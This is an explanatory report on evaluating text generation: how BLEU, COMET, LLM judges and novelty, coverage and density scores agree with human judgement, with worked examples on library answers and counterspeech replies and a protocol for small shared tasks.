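Developers usually need to know whether a gain of a point or two reflects a real improvement, rather than how well a metric correlates with human ratings. Mathur and colleagues compared BLEU with human ratings on 1,362 pairs of systems and found that a gain of 1 to 2 points corresponded to a real improvement only about half the time. Even when the gap was 3 to 5 points, people saw no significant difference in about a quarter of pairs. When BLEU scores did not differ significantly, people still preferred one system in half of those pairs.

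*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for newer systems, a BLEU gap of 3.0 points carries an 80% chance that people would see a significant difference in the same direction. A gap of only 0.87 points has the same chance of passing a significance test on the BLEU scores themselves. That test doesn't measure whether readers would notice the gap, only whether it would hold for a different sample of sentences.

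Neither threshold is reliable when systems differ in style. In the English counterspeech task, TrenTeam led MilaNLP by 43 BLEU points, but the judge still strongly preferred MilaNLP. A rule derived from translation systems, most of which aim at the same kind of output, doesn't necessarily apply when only one of the models being compared has learned a particular annotator's habits.

### The 2025 WMT results

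Lavie and colleagues compared 48 automatic raters on new translations, most of them paragraph-length, in 16 language pairs. Twelve were general-purpose language models that judged each translation without a reference. Two deliberately handicapped baselines show what a metric can score with almost no information. One sees only the source text, and the other only the translation. These are averages over the 14 language pairs that had references:

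| Rater | Ranking systems | Ranking translations of one passage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| BERTScore | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| Sees only the source | 0.509 | 0.193 |

The first column is soft pairwise accuracy, and the second is pairwise accuracy adjusted for ties. The source-only baseline can't distinguish between systems, because they all translate the same source, so its 0.51 in the first column is roughly what a useless metric would score.

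BLEU and BERTScore do better here than their reputation suggests. Both beat COMET-22, a neural network trained on earlier human ratings, and on single passages they beat every general-purpose language model. This surprised the organisers, who checked whether their new accuracy measure was responsible. It wasn't, since the older pairwise accuracy gave nearly the same results. They suggest that harder source texts, longer passages and a wider range of languages may explain the result, but leave the question open.

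The single-passage results are less impressive when compared with the baseline that uses only the translation, which scored 0.494. BLEU, which also uses a reference, scored only about five points higher, and GPT-4.1 scored slightly below the baseline.

#### Metrics that systems have trained on

COMET did poorly partly because some teams had tuned their translation systems to score well on automatic metrics. When Lavie and colleagues kept only systems unlikely to have been tuned this way, mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services, COMET-22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770. BLEU stayed at 0.77, presumably because few teams still tune for it.

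Fine-tuning on a small dataset teaches the model the annotators' wording, which gives BLEU the same problem that COMET had at WMT. BLEU's steady 0.77 agreement with human judgement applies to a setting where most systems haven't learned that wording.

#### Poor references

The quality of the references affects how well metrics agree with human judgement, even when no model has trained on those references. Human raters scored the WMT references along with the systems' translations. The reference scored clearly highest in five language pairs, but ranked around tenth among some 20 systems in three others. BLEU's accuracy at ranking systems was 0.15 lower in the second group, BERTScore's was lower by almost as much, and GPT-4.1's was lower by 0.03. With so few language pairs, other differences between the groups could contribute, but the five metrics with the largest drops all match the output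 to the reference.

These references came from professional translators working from scratch. Small datasets often have weaker ones, such as the hurried counterspeech replies.

WMT has since changed how it gets references, which WMT (2026) describes as either machine translations that people have edited or synthetic ones. In Hanna and Bojar's experiment, when the reference was an edited version of a faulty translation, BLEU almost always scored that faulty translation higher than an independent one. Overlap scores on the 2026 data may therefore favour whichever system supplied the draft.

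### Outside translation

These metrics work best for translation, because the source fixes most of what a good output can say. Reiter's review concluded that the evidence supports using BLEU to check translation systems during development, but not to evaluate other kinds of text or single outputs. For summarisation, Goyal, Li and Durrett reported in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (2022) that people preferred summaries from a prompted GPT-3 to those from fine-tuned models, although GPT-3's had lower ROUGE scores. As in the invented example, people preferred the summaries that were less like the references.

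#### Clinical dialogue

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *When Metrics Disagree*, tested whether a fine-tuned medical model scores better for good reason. They trained Llama-2-7B for one epoch on a dataset of 5,000 exchanges between patients and doctors, using LoRA. ChatGPT had written the exchanges, so the model was learning to imitate another model. They then compared it with the original Llama on overlap metrics and had GPT-4 rate a sample of the answers from 1 to 5, without telling it which model had written them:

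| Measure | Answers | Original Llama | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU (× 100) | 84 | 0.33 | 2.16 |
| ROUGE-L (× 100) | 84 | 17.0 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4: accuracy | 20 | 2.80 | 2.65 |
| GPT-4: comprehensiveness | 20 | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| GPT-4: helpfulness | 20 | 3.25 | 3.15 |
| GPT-4: relevance | 20 | 2.75 | 2.60 |

The gains on the overlap metrics are statistically significant, but none of the differences in GPT-4's ratings is, so Sun and colleagues go too far in calling the disagreement profound. With 20 answers, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate improvement or decline in the ratings. BLEU rose by 549%, but it started near zero, so the gain is less than two points out of 100.

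In this study, overlap clearly rose after fine-tuning, but GPT-4's ratings did not visibly improve. The fine-tuned model should have won the comparison easily, since in some published samples the original Llama goes on to write the patient's next lines as well. No doctor rated the answers, so the study can't show which model gave safer advice. Sun and colleagues say that judging this needs medical experts.

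### BLEU against good references

The best evidence in BLEU's favour comes from Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*. They took 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see answers from two models and choose the better one. For each prompt, they had other language models write references, and counted how often the answer with the higher BLEU was also the one the user had chosen:

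| Method | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| Always choose the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model | 60.9% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references by strong models | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

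A reward model, like the one Ziegler and colleagues trained for summaries, predicts which answer people will prefer. BLEU's agreement with human preferences is within a few points of that of two strong reward models. Elsewhere the paper reports 75.6% for the larger model, which would make the gap smaller. With 889 prompts, the margin of error on each figure is about three points. ROUGE-L and BERTScore did about as well as BLEU. Averaging BLEU with a reward model's score worked better than using either alone, so BLEU must measure something that the reward model doesn't.

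In one example, a user asks for the world population in 2000, with the answer in both Ukrainian and English. The answer with the right figure and both languages gets the higher BLEU score because it shares "6.1" and the language labels with the reference. Answers that have the correct facts and follow the requested format often share words with the reference. BLEU works less well in mathematics, where two correct solutions can look quite different.

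BLEU needed good references of a suitable length to agree well with human judgement. With references from the weakest model, it did worse than choosing the longer answer. Gemini is a strong model, but its references were 4.5 times as long as the answers, while Claude's were 1.6 times as long. Across reference models, agreement tended to fall as this length mismatch grew (correlation −0.78).

#### Why BLEU did so much better here

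Chang and colleagues' result doesn't contradict the counterspeech ranking, because neither answer in a Chatbot Arena pair comes from a model fine-tuned on a few hundred of the references. In those pairs, the answer that shares more wording with the reference probably shares more of its content too. This no longer holds after fine-tuning on the references, because a model can pick up their wording without their content.

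The test was also fairly easy. Chang and colleagues removed ties, which are the closest cases, along with very short and very long texts. Always choosing the longer answer agrees with human judgement 65% of the time, only nine points less than BLEU with five references. Some of BLEU's success may come from its brevity penalty, but neither the penalty nor n-gram precision achieved high agreement by itself.

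The choice of references matters for a developer with a small dataset. Five strong models writing independently produce more varied wording than one annotator editing a source passage, and a model can't have memorised references written after it was trained.

### Training a model to raise its score

A metric's scores can match human ratings on existing outputs but stop matching them once a model is trained to raise those scores. Paulus, Xiong and Socher reported in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) that training a summariser directly on ROUGE raised its ROUGE score but made its summaries less readable.

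Chang and colleagues tried the same thing with BLEU and a modern language model, using a method called GRPO. For each prompt, the model writes eight answers. BLEU scores each one against a reference, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. They trained on 5,000 prompts for one epoch, choosing prompts on which the original model's BLEU was lowest. These are average scores on four benchmarks of general instructions, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge:

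| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (for Llama, some initial fine-tuning) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO with random scores | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO with a reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, one epoch | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

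Training on BLEU clearly improved the models. The random-score control rules out the possibility that GRPO training would have helped with any reward. But ordinary fine-tuning on the same references did as well or better when it ran for as many steps, which meant several passes over the data. BLEU is therefore a usable training signal, but training on it is not obviously a better use of references than fine-tuning on them directly.

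The judge is a language model, so Chang and colleagues also ran a human comparison. Two annotators compared 120 answers from the BLEU-trained Qwen2.5-7B with answers from the version trained on a reward model, without knowing which was which. One rated the BLEU-trained answer as good or better in 67.5% of cases, and the other did so in 52.5%. These figures include ties, so the second annotator preferred the other model's answer in the remaining 47.5%. Both annotators are co-authors of the paper, and they agreed only fairly well (0.34, where 0 is chance). The results are consistent with the two models being roughly equal, but the comparison couldn't detect a modest difference.

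On two of three sets of factual questions, the BLEU-trained model also made more supported claims than the version trained with a reward model. It didn't seem to be exploiting stock phrases from the references. It began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!", but fewer than 1% of the references open with that word, so BLEU can't have rewarded that opening much.

#### What changed since 2017?

Chang and colleagues credit stronger starting models, better references and better training algorithms. The first seems especially plausible because a large pretrained model already writes fluently, so most of its eight answers are readable and BLEU is only needed to rank them. A weaker model's answers will include broken text that happens to match more n-grams, and training then makes such text more common. Llama needed some ordinary fine-tuning before GRPO worked on it at all, which fits this explanation.

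The tasks also differ. A summariser always has an article to copy from, and news summaries are similar in form. Chang and colleagues' prompts cover many kinds of request, mostly writing tasks, so no single stock answer would score well on all of them.

Training a model with BLEU as the reward fails when the prompts or references are unsuitable. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 prompts, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 45.3 after training on the hardest prompts but only 33.4 after training on the easiest, slightly below the untrained model. When trained with Gemini's long references, it reached just 34.6. A developer using unsuitable references could see the BLEU reward rise during training and end up with a model no better than before.

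### Can an LLM judge do better?

Developers who give up on overlap metrics usually turn to an LLM judge. At WMT in 2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 ranked systems more accurately than BLEU did, without using reference translations. *CompactQE* (Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues) reports that even open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters rank translation systems more accurately than traditional neural metrics. *Hy-MT3* (2026) cites the October 2026 findings of the WMT evaluation task, which are subtitled "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators".

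Accuracy in judging whole systems doesn't carry over to single outputs, where Claude 4 scored 0.352 at WMT, far below BLEU's 0.543. This matters for the counterspeech judge, whose tournament method comes from Zubiaga and colleagues. In 2024 they validated the method by comparing its ranking of whole systems with human preferences. That comparison supports using the judge to rank entries overall, but gives much less support for using it to select individual replies.

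#### Length

A bias towards longer text is the best-known bias of LLM judges and the hardest to separate from quality. In the counterspeech task, the judge's scores rose with the average length of an entry's replies. But people also prefer longer answers, and always choosing the longer one matches their choice 65% of the time. A judge that did the same would therefore agree with people on most pairs without assessing the content of either text.

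A judge's agreement rate is easier to interpret when reported next to the rate that length alone achieves. If a judge agrees with people 75% of the time and length alone gets 65%, the judge's assessment of content adds at most ten percentage points. A stricter test uses only pairs of similar length, so the judge can't rely on length.

#### Style and a model's own outputs

A judge may also favour a fluent, conversational style, or text that resembles its own. Sun and colleagues suspect a style bias in their clinical study, where GPT-4 rated the original Llama slightly higher than their fine-tuned model. A bias towards similar text might have been expected to favour the fine-tuned model, which had learned from answers by ChatGPT, made by the same company as GPT-4. With 20 answers and no significant difference, the data can't show whether either bias affected the ratings.

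One WMT entry comes close to a direct test of self-preference. The UvA-MT team scored translations by the probability their own model assigned to them, and the same model had produced some of the translations. Its accuracy at ranking systems was 0.466, lower than that of the baseline that sees only the source. A model tends to assign high probability to its own wording, but this can't be the main reason for the low accuracy. When Lavie and colleagues kept only general-purpose models and public services, a selection that should exclude UvA-MT's own translations, accuracy fell further, to 0.374. A model that is asked to judge quality, instead of being used to compute probabilities, might show more or less bias.

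#### Systems that have trained on the judge

LLM judges can lose their accuracy in the same way as COMET. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that teams may already have used such judges to optimise their systems. The WMT organisers combined several metrics and judges for the preliminary ranking, then replaced it with human ratings. HuaweiTSC's gain from using the judge to select counterspeech replies shows that the effect can be large.

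A developer who compares a fine-tuned model with a prompted one should therefore check the judge on that comparison. People would rate pairs with one answer from each model, and the judge would be given each pair in both orders, in case it favours the first answer. A hundred pairs are enough to distinguish a good judge from random guessing, but an agreement rate of 75% would have a margin of error of more than eight points. Distinguishing that judge from the length rule would take several hundred pairs.

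## How can copying and memorization be detected?

To find out where a model got its words, a developer has to compare the output with the input, the training set or both, because an overlap score can't show this. The usual measures count shared words, and most of them are hard to interpret without the same number for human-written text.

### One answer, two possible sources

Suppose the library's model correctly answers the question about opening hours with the librarian's exact reference: "The library opens at nine in the morning and closes at six in the evening on weekdays." To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the training set contains only the answer about the other branch, which is identical except that it says "ten" instead of "nine".

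N-gram novelty is the share of the output's n-grams that never occur in the training set. The word "nine" is new, so every n-gram containing it is new, and all the others occur in the training answer:

| n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New n-grams | 1/17 | 2/16 | 3/15 | 4/14 | 5/10 | 5/6 | 5/5 |
| Novelty | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

The same sentence can be 6% or 100% novel depending on the n-gram length n, so McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021), in *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, plotted novelty for every n from 1 to 10. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG*, extended the curve to much longer n-grams with an index that searches 334 billion tokens quickly, though a few thousand training examples can be searched without one.

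Measuring the longest match with the training set avoids having to choose n. In this example, the longest match is 12 words, from "in the morning" to the end. Merrill and colleagues also record, at each word, the length of the longest run ending there that occurs in the training set. These lengths average 5.2 over the 17 words. Unlike the maximum, the average rises when an output contains many medium-length matches.

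A developer can also compute BLEU between the output and each training answer and keep the highest score, which is 0.83 here. The developer can then read the output beside the training answer that produced that score. However, this method understates copying when the output is pieced together from several answers. If a 20-word output takes its first ten words from one 20-word answer and the rest from another, its BLEU against either is about 0.46.

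The novelty score in the counterspeech task goes back to Wang and Wan (2018), in *SentiGAN*. It uses Jaccard similarity, the number of words two texts share divided by the number of different words in both together. For outputs $s_1, \dots, s_N$ and training texts $c_j$, in the form that *CounterGeDi* (2022) prints:

$$\text{novelty} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1 - \max_j \frac{|s_i \cap c_j|}{|s_i \cup c_j|}\right)$$

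Bengoetxea's master's thesis on counterspeech in Spanish and Basque works through an example with single words. By the same method, the library answer shares 12 of its 13 different words with the training answer. The two texts have 14 different words in total, so novelty is 1 − 12/14, or 0.14.

Self-BLEU and repetition rate compare a model's outputs with one another. Self-BLEU is the average BLEU score of the outputs when each is scored against the others as references. If the model answers a second question with the memorised sentence about the other branch, self-BLEU for the pair is 0.83. Repetition rate is based on the share of n-grams that occur more than once in the generated text, counted in fixed-size windows so that long and short collections can be compared. In the library answer, three of the 13 different words ("the", "at" and "in") recur. Both measures can detect a model that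 gives everyone the same reply, but not one that recites a different training answer each time.

For copying from the input, Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, defined coverage and density. A program goes through the output and marks the longest fragments that also occur in the input. If the output has $|S|$ words and the fragments f have lengths $|f|$:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_f |f|, \qquad \text{density} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_f |f|^2$$

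Coverage is the share of the output's words that lie in some fragment. Density is the average length of the fragment a word belongs to, with unmatched words counting as zero. The library answer shares "the" and a run of 14 words with the passage, so coverage is 15/17 and density is (1 + 196)/17:

| Measure | Compared with | Score | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-gram novelty | training set | 0.29 | reworded borrowing |
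| Longest match | training set | 12 words | many short borrowings |
| Highest BLEU | each training answer | 0.83 | text pieced together from several answers |
| Wang and Wan's novelty | each training answer | 0.14 | word order |
| Self-BLEU | the second output | 0.83 | varied recitation |
| Coverage | input | 0.88 | whether matches form long runs |
| Density | input | 11.6 | reworded borrowing |

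By these numbers, the answer looks copied from both the passage and the training set, and counting cannot show which one the model used. The developer can test this by changing the passage to say that the library opens at eight. If the model then writes "eight", it is using the passage, and if it still writes "ten", it is probably repeating the training set.

### The pasted counterspeech reply

The replies to the message about Jews controlling Hollywood show how coverage and density work on real outputs. Compared with the five knowledge sentences, and ignoring capitals and punctuation, they come out as follows:

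| Reply | Longest fragment | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrenTeam | 20 words | 1.00 | 17.2 |
| Human reference | 19 words | 0.72 | 11.5 |
| MilaNLP | 3 words | 0.39 | 0.6 |

TrenTeam's reply consists entirely of two copied fragments, of 20 and 13 words. Its density is 17.2, but the reference scores 11.5, so a high density alone does not prove a fault. The reference differs because the annotator added a 13-word question, and coverage reflects this difference better than density does. MilaNLP's coverage of 0.39 comes mostly from single words such as "the" and "industry", which almost any reply on the subject would contain.

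Any table of copying scores should include scores for the human references, because a developer needs them for comparison before calling a summariser's output too close to its source. *Multi-News* (2019) calculated two such scores, coverage and density, for the human summaries in its dataset.

### Why does a raw novelty score mislead?

A high novelty score can come from good new writing, from nonsense or from a borrowed answer in other words. Take the memorised sentence about the other branch, which is the wrong answer here, and disguise it in two ways:

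| Output | 4-gram novelty | Longest match | Wang and Wan's novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 0.29 | 12 words | 0.14 |
| The memorised answer with its words in reverse order | 1.00 | 1 word | 0 |
| "On weekdays, you can visit the library between 10 am and 6 pm." | 1.00 | 2 words | 0.76 |

4-gram novelty flags only the correct answer as possibly copied. Wang and Wan's score ignores word order, so it flags the reversed sentence, but it misses the reworded one. None of these measures can detect the wrong opening time, which came straight from the training set.

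Embeddings can help find copied text that has been reworded. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) looked up the closest training sentences for some of its model's outputs, once by shared 3-grams and once by cosine similarity between sentence embeddings. The embedding search also returns sentences that are only on the same topic, so someone has to read the results, which takes about an afternoon for a small dataset.

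#### The human baseline

People reuse phrases too, so a model's novelty is informative only when compared with that of unseen human text of the same kind. McCoy and colleagues compared text generated by models trained on Wikipedia with held-out Wikipedia articles. In the human text, 6% of bigrams and 31% of trigrams did not appear in the training data, compared with 2% to 3% of bigrams and 17% to 22% of trigrams in the models' text. For sequences longer than six words, the models' text was more novel than the human text.

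Some cases were much more extreme than that average. GPT-2, trained on other web pages, occasionally reproduced a passage of more than 1,000 words. All three Wikipedia models produced the same 100-word passage, which occurs 56 times in the training set because Wikipedia has a nearly identical article for each year of the Boat Race, a rowing competition. McCoy and colleagues suspect that such repetition leads models to copy long passages.

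Duplicates can also spoil the baseline. Merrill and colleagues first compared Pythia, a family of open language models, with held-out documents from the same collection as its training data. A quarter of those documents shared a run of 50 tokens with the training set, and 2.4% of them were in it whole. They then used text written after the collection was made. These are the averages of their match length, taken at every token:

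| Text | Average match with the training set |
|---|---|
| Held-out documents from the same collection | 29.9 tokens |
| Pythia, 12 billion parameters | 6.2 tokens |
| Documents written later | 4.7 tokens |

Pythia looks much more original than people with the first baseline, but copies somewhat more than they do with the second. Randomly splitting a small dataset can easily produce the first kind of baseline.

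The decoding method also affects novelty scores. With ordinary sampling, 93% of Pythia's 10-grams were new, compared with 69% when it always took the most probable token. Novelty scores are therefore comparable only if the models generated text in the same way.

#### Novelty scores in the counterspeech task

In the English counterspeech results, novelty scores barely differ between the human references, at 77.7, and the 28 entries, which range from 76.5 to 83.7. HuaweiTSC's entry with replies selected by the judge and RSSN's second entry both have a novelty of 80.8, but HuaweiTSC's is ninth by judge score, with 2,087.5, and RSSN's is last, with 59.

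Part of the variation probably reflects reply length. The eight entries with a novelty above 82 also have the eight longest replies. In Wang and Wan's formula, extra words enlarge the combined vocabulary and so lower the similarity. An output that only repeats a training answer has a novelty of 0. If it also uses twice as many new words as it copied, its novelty rises to 0.67, even though it still contains the copied passage.

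The organisers may not have used that formula. Bonaldi and colleagues cite Wang and Wan but describe a measure that identifies n-grams that recur in the generated text and also appear in the training data. Repetition rate separates the English systems a little better, at 4.2 for fine-tuned entries and 3.7 for the others, compared with 3.8 for the references. In the other three languages, the fine-tuned entries were slightly less repetitive than the others.

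Novelty scores are hard to interpret without a human baseline. Wang and Wan trained systems to generate short reviews, and their smallest dataset had about 1,500 customer reviews. Their best system had a novelty of 0.55 on that dataset and 0.40 on film reviews, higher than the systems they compared it with. They reported how varied real reviews are, but not how novel held-out real reviews would be, so readers can't tell whether 0.40 means heavy copying.

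For a small task, a list of the outputs whose longest match is longer than any human reference's is more useful than an average novelty score, and the list is short enough for someone to read.

### Does n-gram novelty track human judgements of originality?

Recent tests suggest that n-gram novelty, which some researchers now use to measure creativity, measures it poorly. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 26 professional writers read fiction passages by people and language models. The writers judged individual expressions, and an expression counted as creative if it made sense alone, fitted its context and seemed original. The n-gram measure was a form of perplexity, calculated from how often word sequences occur in the models' training data.

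Writers were more likely to call an expression creative if it was more novel, but they did not do so in about 91% of ratings in the most novel quarter. That share is high partly because they found only about 7% of all expressions original. In text by two open models, but not in human writing, more novel expressions were less likely to fit the passage around them.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, tested the Creativity Index, which measures how much of a text consists of word sequences not found on the web:

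| More creative group | Less creative group | Creativity Index |
|---|---|---|
| Stories by people | Stories by language models | 0.72 and 0.53 |
| Unconventional solutions to practical problems | Conventional solutions | 0.76 and 0.75 |
| Accepted research papers | Rejected papers | 0.71 and 0.71 |

The index distinguishes creative texts from the others only among the stories, where "creative" meant written by a person. It may be detecting the wording of language models there, and it doesn't detect new ideas.

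*CLIN* (2026), a framework for scoring short Persian literary texts, measures originality with perplexity instead. It combines how unusual a text is in general with how unusual it is for its topic. Plain perplexity did no better than n-grams in Lu and colleagues' tests, where the models' stories had slightly higher perplexity than the human ones. LLM judges can also be inconsistent. When the same judge rated a text three times, its ratings agreed in only 40% of cases.

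*Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines novelty and quality in one score. The score is the harmonic mean, 2oq/(o + q), where o is the share of unseen n-grams and q is a quality rating from an LLM judge, both between 0 and 1. Nonsense with o = 1 and q = 0 scores zero, and so does a perfect recitation, which has o = 0. On single lines of poetry, the open model OLMo-7B had more unseen 5-grams than the human references (41% against 36%) but much lower quality (0.39 against 0.63). Raising the sampling temperature, which makes improbable words more likely, increased originality until the loss of quality outweighed the gain.

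All of this concerns creative writing. A library's answer about opening hours doesn't need to be original, so such answers shouldn't be ranked by novelty, even in combination with quality. For these answers, the measures are useful for finding passages that somebody should check.

### A protocol for a small shared task

Organisers can prevent much of the trouble before anyone trains a model, and most of the steps are cheap.

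#### Splitting the data

Near-duplicates should be removed before the data is split, or at least kept in the same split, so that a model doesn't score well by repeating memorised answers. A set of 600 examples has about 180,000 pairs, so a program can compare them all. It can link examples that share a long run of words or most of their vocabulary, and a person can link paraphrases found by embedding search. Each linked group then goes into one split. Different replies to the same message belong in one group, and so do translations, since a multilingual model could learn the answer to a Basque test item from its Spanish version in the training set.

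Holding out whole topics is a stricter test. The counterspeech messages target five groups of people, and leaving one group out of training would provide between 88 and 169 English test items, depending on the group. But this test can be harsher than real use. Library visitors, for example, keep asking the same questions, and a system that has learned the standard answers is working as intended.

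The test set can include topics seen in training and topics that were not, with a separate score for each group. A lower score on the unseen topics may reflect their difficulty rather than memorization. If difficulty is the cause, the score of a prompted model that never trained on the data should drop about as much.

#### Control scores

Four extra rows in the results table would help readers interpret the rest:

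| Control | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| The input, returned unchanged | how much credit the metric gives for copying |
| The answer to the nearest training question | how much credit reuse can earn |
| Each system's outputs, shuffled among the test items | how much of its score comes from text that suits any input |
| A second human answer | what a good answer in different words scores |

Copying the input or returning the nearest training answer has scored close to or above trained models on several datasets. The organisers can compute the third row without access to the models. If a model always gives the same output for the same input, shuffling its inputs only changes the order of its outputs, so the organisers can shuffle the submitted file instead. To test whether a system uses one part of its input, such as the knowledge sentences, they have to run it again with that part replaced.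 Random noise, as in the EEG experiments, is a rougher substitute.

The second human answer should come from someone who hasn't read the first. If it scores lower than most of the systems' outputs, the metric is rewarding the first annotator's wording. At the counterspeech annotator's pace, writing 100 more replies would take just under six hours.

#### Equal length

Output length affects overlap metrics, novelty scores, and ratings by LLM judges and people, so the fairest remedy is a word limit that every team knows in advance. For references of 33 words, a limit of 40 would leave some room. Cutting longer replies afterwards is worse because it removes their conclusions and leaves broken sentences. If the outputs already exist, organisers can compare pairs of similar length.

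#### How much can 100 test items show?

If one system wins a share p of N independent comparisons, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

With 100 comparisons and a win rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is 9.8 percentage points. A system that wins 58 of 100 comparisons could have a true win rate from 48% to 68%, so it may be no better than its opponent. Leaving ties aside, it needs 61 wins to rule out an even match at the usual 5% level, and it has an 80% chance of getting them only if its true win rate is at least about 64%. If the true rate is 55%, the same chance of detecting a difference requires nearly 800 items. Dividing 100 items equally between seen and unseen topics widens the margin to 14 points for each half.

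This limit also applies to tournaments. TrenTeam's 41% win rate in English comes from 2,800 comparisons, which would give a margin of 1.8 points if they were independent. But they involve only 100 of its replies, and a poor reply tends to lose to many opponents. In the worst case, where each reply either beats everyone or loses to everyone, the margin is 9.6 points. The real margin lies between the two. Organisers can estimate it by drawing 100 test messages at random, allowing repeats, recalculating the win rates and doing this a thousand times. The same method works for BLEU. MilaNLP's 49-point lead is too large to be due to chance under any of these assumptions, but the two-point gap between HuaweiTSC's first and third entries could be.

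Luck also tends to inflate the top-ranked system's score. Suppose 28 systems, each with a true win rate of 50% against the human reference, are tested on 100 items with independent errors. The highest observed win rate will be about 60% on average.

#### A hidden test set and human raters

A second test set, which no team sees before submitting its final system, guards against this kind of luck. It also helps identify systems tuned to the first set, as CODEOFCONDUCT's was in the counterspeech task. The NeurIPS 2023 competition on efficient fine-tuning had an open stage with public tasks and a closed stage with unseen ones, and its organisers later reported that top models had overfitted heavily to the public benchmarks. Teams have to submit a program instead of a file of answers, and the organisers have to run it on the hidden set. In a small task, they could limit this to the top five entries.

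People should then rate a random sample of outputs in shuffled order, without knowing which system produced them. The sample should include the copied input and the second human answer. If raters dislike the copied input but the metric scores it highly, the metric is at fault. If they like it, copying may be acceptable for the task. Raters should be told whether copying counts against an answer, or they will decide for themselves. Comparing four systems with the human reference on 100 items, with two raters for each pair, takes 800 judgements, or less than seven hours of work at half a minute each.
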